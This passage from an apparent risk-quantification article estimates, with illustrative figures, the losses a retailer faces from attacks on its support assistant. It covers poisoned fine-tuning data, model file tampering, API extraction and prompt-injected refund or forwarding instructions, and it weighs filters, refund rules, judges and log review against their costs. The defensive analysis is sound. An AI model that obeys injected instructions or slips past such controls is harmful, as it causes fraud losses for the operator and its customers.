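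Eslamimehr names shared training data, base models, content policies and infrastructure as reasons why layers fail together. Layers also fail together because some attacks are harder for any model to recognise. In Yang's data, this difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how it was measured. An attacker who can test the full system will also search for whatever the layers have in common.

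Layers are more likely to fail separately if they work differently and use different information. The retailer's filter and its assistant are both language models reading the same email, so the same false story may fool both. The refund rule reads the order database, which the email can't change. Eslamimehr recommends buying models from different companies so that they fail separately, but Yang found no clear advantage when the records reliably showed which model had answered.

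Human review is also a layer, and it is easy to include it in a risk calculation even when nobody is reviewing. One of Yang's judges flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviewers stopped all 47, and 9.8% if there were no reviewers.

### The support assistant's four paths

The retailer can estimate how much its controls reduce the risk from the four attack paths it drew earlier. All the numbers here are illustrative. Without controls, the refund tool can pay up to €10,000 to any account.

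The refund rule is designed to stop every mismatched refund. But suppose a forgotten staff login lets 1% of refunds bypass the rule, and the rule works 98% of the time on the rest. It would then let through about 3% of fraudulent requests.

The three percentages multiplied for each path in the table are the chances that the attacker gets in, that the model does what the attacker needs, and that the attacker profits.

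| Path | Campaigns per year | Loss per success | Chance per campaign before | Yearly loss before | Chance per campaign after | Yearly loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 0.2 | €40,000 | 50% × 50% × 100% = 25% | €2,000 | 10% × 50% × 3% = 0.15% | €12 |
| Tampered model file | 0.1 | €40,000 | 50% × 80% × 100% = 40% | €1,600 | 5% × 80% × 3% = 0.12% | €5 |
| Extraction through the API | 0.5 | €30,000 | 100% × 80% × 75% = 60% | €9,000 | 100% × 20% × 75% = 15% | €2,250 |
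| Injected refund instruction | 20 | €10,000 | 100% × 50% × 100% = 50% | €100,000 | 100% × 50% × 3% = 1.5% | €3,000 |
| Total | | | | €112,600 | | €5,267 |

The "after" columns assume the four controls chosen earlier: the cap on examples per customer, the fingerprint check, account checks with quotas, and the refund rule. The refund rule protects every path except extraction and accounts for most of the improvement.

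A thief's overall chance of stealing refund money now depends mostly on the least protected path, injection. If the three refund paths were independent and the thief tried them all, the chance would be about 1.8%. Halving injection's chance of success would lower that to about 1.0%, while eliminating both the poisoned data and the tampered file would lower it only to 1.5%.

The three paths share the refund rule, so they are not independent. This doesn't change the expected loss, since averages add up whether or not the paths are connected, but it makes bad years worse. If somebody switches the rule off by mistake for a week, each campaign of injected emails that week again has a 50% chance of success, and attackers can also profit from any backdoor already in the model. An attacker who returns every week will eventually find the gap, so the 98% reliability figure is too optimistic for persistent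 attackers.

The estimates in the table also depend on attackers continuing to use the same paths. Suppose the thieves notice that injected refunds no longer work, and start using hidden instructions to make the assistant forward convincing requests to staff, who can approve exceptional refunds. If all 20 campaigns move to this fifth path, with a 10% chance of success and a €5,000 loss each time, they cost an average of €10,000 a year. The loss from the injection path falls to zero, but the total rises from €5,267 to €12,267. The controls still prevent nearly 90% of the original loss, but the remaining loss is more than twice what the retailer estimated.

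### Where to spend the next euro

A control's value depends on which controls are already in place. The next table uses the same illustrative inputs to show how much each control would save in a year if added first and if added after the refund rule. Costs include the work that false alarms create.

| Control | Yearly cost | Saved as the first control | Saved after the refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
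| Refund rule | €5,000 | €100,500 | n/a |
| Email filter | €8,000 | €79,000 | €2,400 |
| Account checks and quotas | €4,000 | €6,750 | €6,750 |
| Cap on examples per customer | €200 | €1,600 | €48 |
| Fingerprint check | €100 | €1,440 | €43 |

The filter stops 84% of injected emails, as in the earlier estimate. With it in place, the chance that at least one of a campaign's many emails makes the assistant obey falls from 50% to 10.6%. The filter would save almost ten times its cost if it were the first control added, but it costs more than three times what it saves once the refund rule is in place.

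On these figures, the cap and the fingerprint check now also cost more than they save. But the calculation covers only stolen refunds, not the risk of fake payment links. Both controls are cheap enough that preventing a small part of the harm from those links would justify their cost.

Adding layers can stop more attacks, but it can also raise the rate of false alarms, because a legitimate request fails if any one layer blocks it. Three independent filters that each block 1% of ordinary emails together block about 3%. An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by holding suspicious messages for review instead of rejecting them. In Patil's simulation, separating flagged messages from blocked ones lowered the effective rate of false alarms from 13.8% to 2.9%. Someone then has to review the flagged messages, and flagging prevents an attack only if the system holds the message until then.

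Repairing an existing control faster can be better value than buying another. The FAIR Institute gives the example of a company with a 10% yearly chance of losing $10 million through an attack on its website. The company adds a firewall that fails twice a year and stays broken for an average of 45 days each time, because staff check it only every 90 days. The firewall works about 78% of the time, which lowers the chance of a loss to about 2% and saves about $800,000 a year. If staff checked it weekly, the average failure would last 3.5 days, and by the same formula the chance would fall to about 0.2%, saving roughly another $200,000 without a new product.

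The retailer could do the same by attempting a refund to the wrong card every morning and confirming that the payment service rejects it. If this shortened the rule's one yearly failure from seven days to one, it would save about €1,700 a year on the injection path, for perhaps €300 of work. The check makes prevention more reliable by detecting a broken control, but it does not detect attacks.

Detecting the attacks themselves is the better investment when the preventive controls already stop most of what they can, the loss can be reversed and there is time to act. The fifth path is a good candidate. Suppose the bank can recall a payment within 48 hours, the logs record 95% of fraudulent payments, and a reviewer recognises 70% of those. If a recall always recovers the full amount, the expected savings on a €10,000 yearly loss depend mostly on how often the reviewer checks the logs.

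| Reviews | Chance of recovering a payment | Saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 67% | €6,650 |
| Weekly | 19% | €1,900 |
| Monthly | 4% | €440 |

A daily review that cost €3,000 would be better value than the email filter. It could also catch fraud through a path the retailer never thought to draw. It would not reduce the harm from model extraction, because the retailer can't recall the extracted copy.

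### Guessed inputs and false precision

The inputs to these calculations are guesses. Nobody knows whether the retailer will face 20 injection campaigns a year, and multiplying several guesses produces a total, such as €5,267, that looks much more exact than it is. A manager may trust the total because it has four digits, or an employee may adjust an input until a favoured project looks worthwhile.

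Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The nine cybersecurity experts in their study disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers still publish the numbers because specific estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two managers who both call a risk "medium" may not realise that one expects two campaigns a year and the other expects 50.

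Ranges make the uncertainty visible. The FAIR Institute puts accuracy ahead of precision, so a wide range that contains the right answer is better than an exact figure that is wrong. For the injection path after controls, the retailer might use these:

- 5 to 100 campaigns per year
- a 20% to 80% chance that the model obeys during a campaign
- a 1% to 10% chance that the refund rule fails to stop the payment
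- a loss of €2,000 to €10,000 per success

Multiplying all the low values gives €20 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives €80,000. Neither extreme is likely, because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value from each range and multiplies the values. For this simple case, a formula gives a similar answer. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated and each estimate follows a lognormal distribution, the yearly loss has a 90% chance of being between about €150 and €11,000. The average is close to the original €3,000, but there is a 50% chance that the loss is below about €1,300. If the errors are related, for example because attackers are more skilled than the retailer thinks, the range is wider.

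Such a wide range can still support a decision. Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see whether the best choice changes. If there were only one injection campaign a year instead of 20, the refund rule would still save about €8,300 and cost €5,000, so the retailer doesn't need a better estimate of the number of campaigns before building the rule.

The decision about the email filter is less certain. With the refund rule in place, the filter saves €2,400 and costs €8,000. But if the rule's yearly failure went unnoticed for 36 days instead of seven, about 10% of fraudulent requests would get through, and the filter's savings would roughly cover its cost. The retailer should therefore find out how quickly its staff would notice a broken refund rule before it spends more time estimating the number of thieves.
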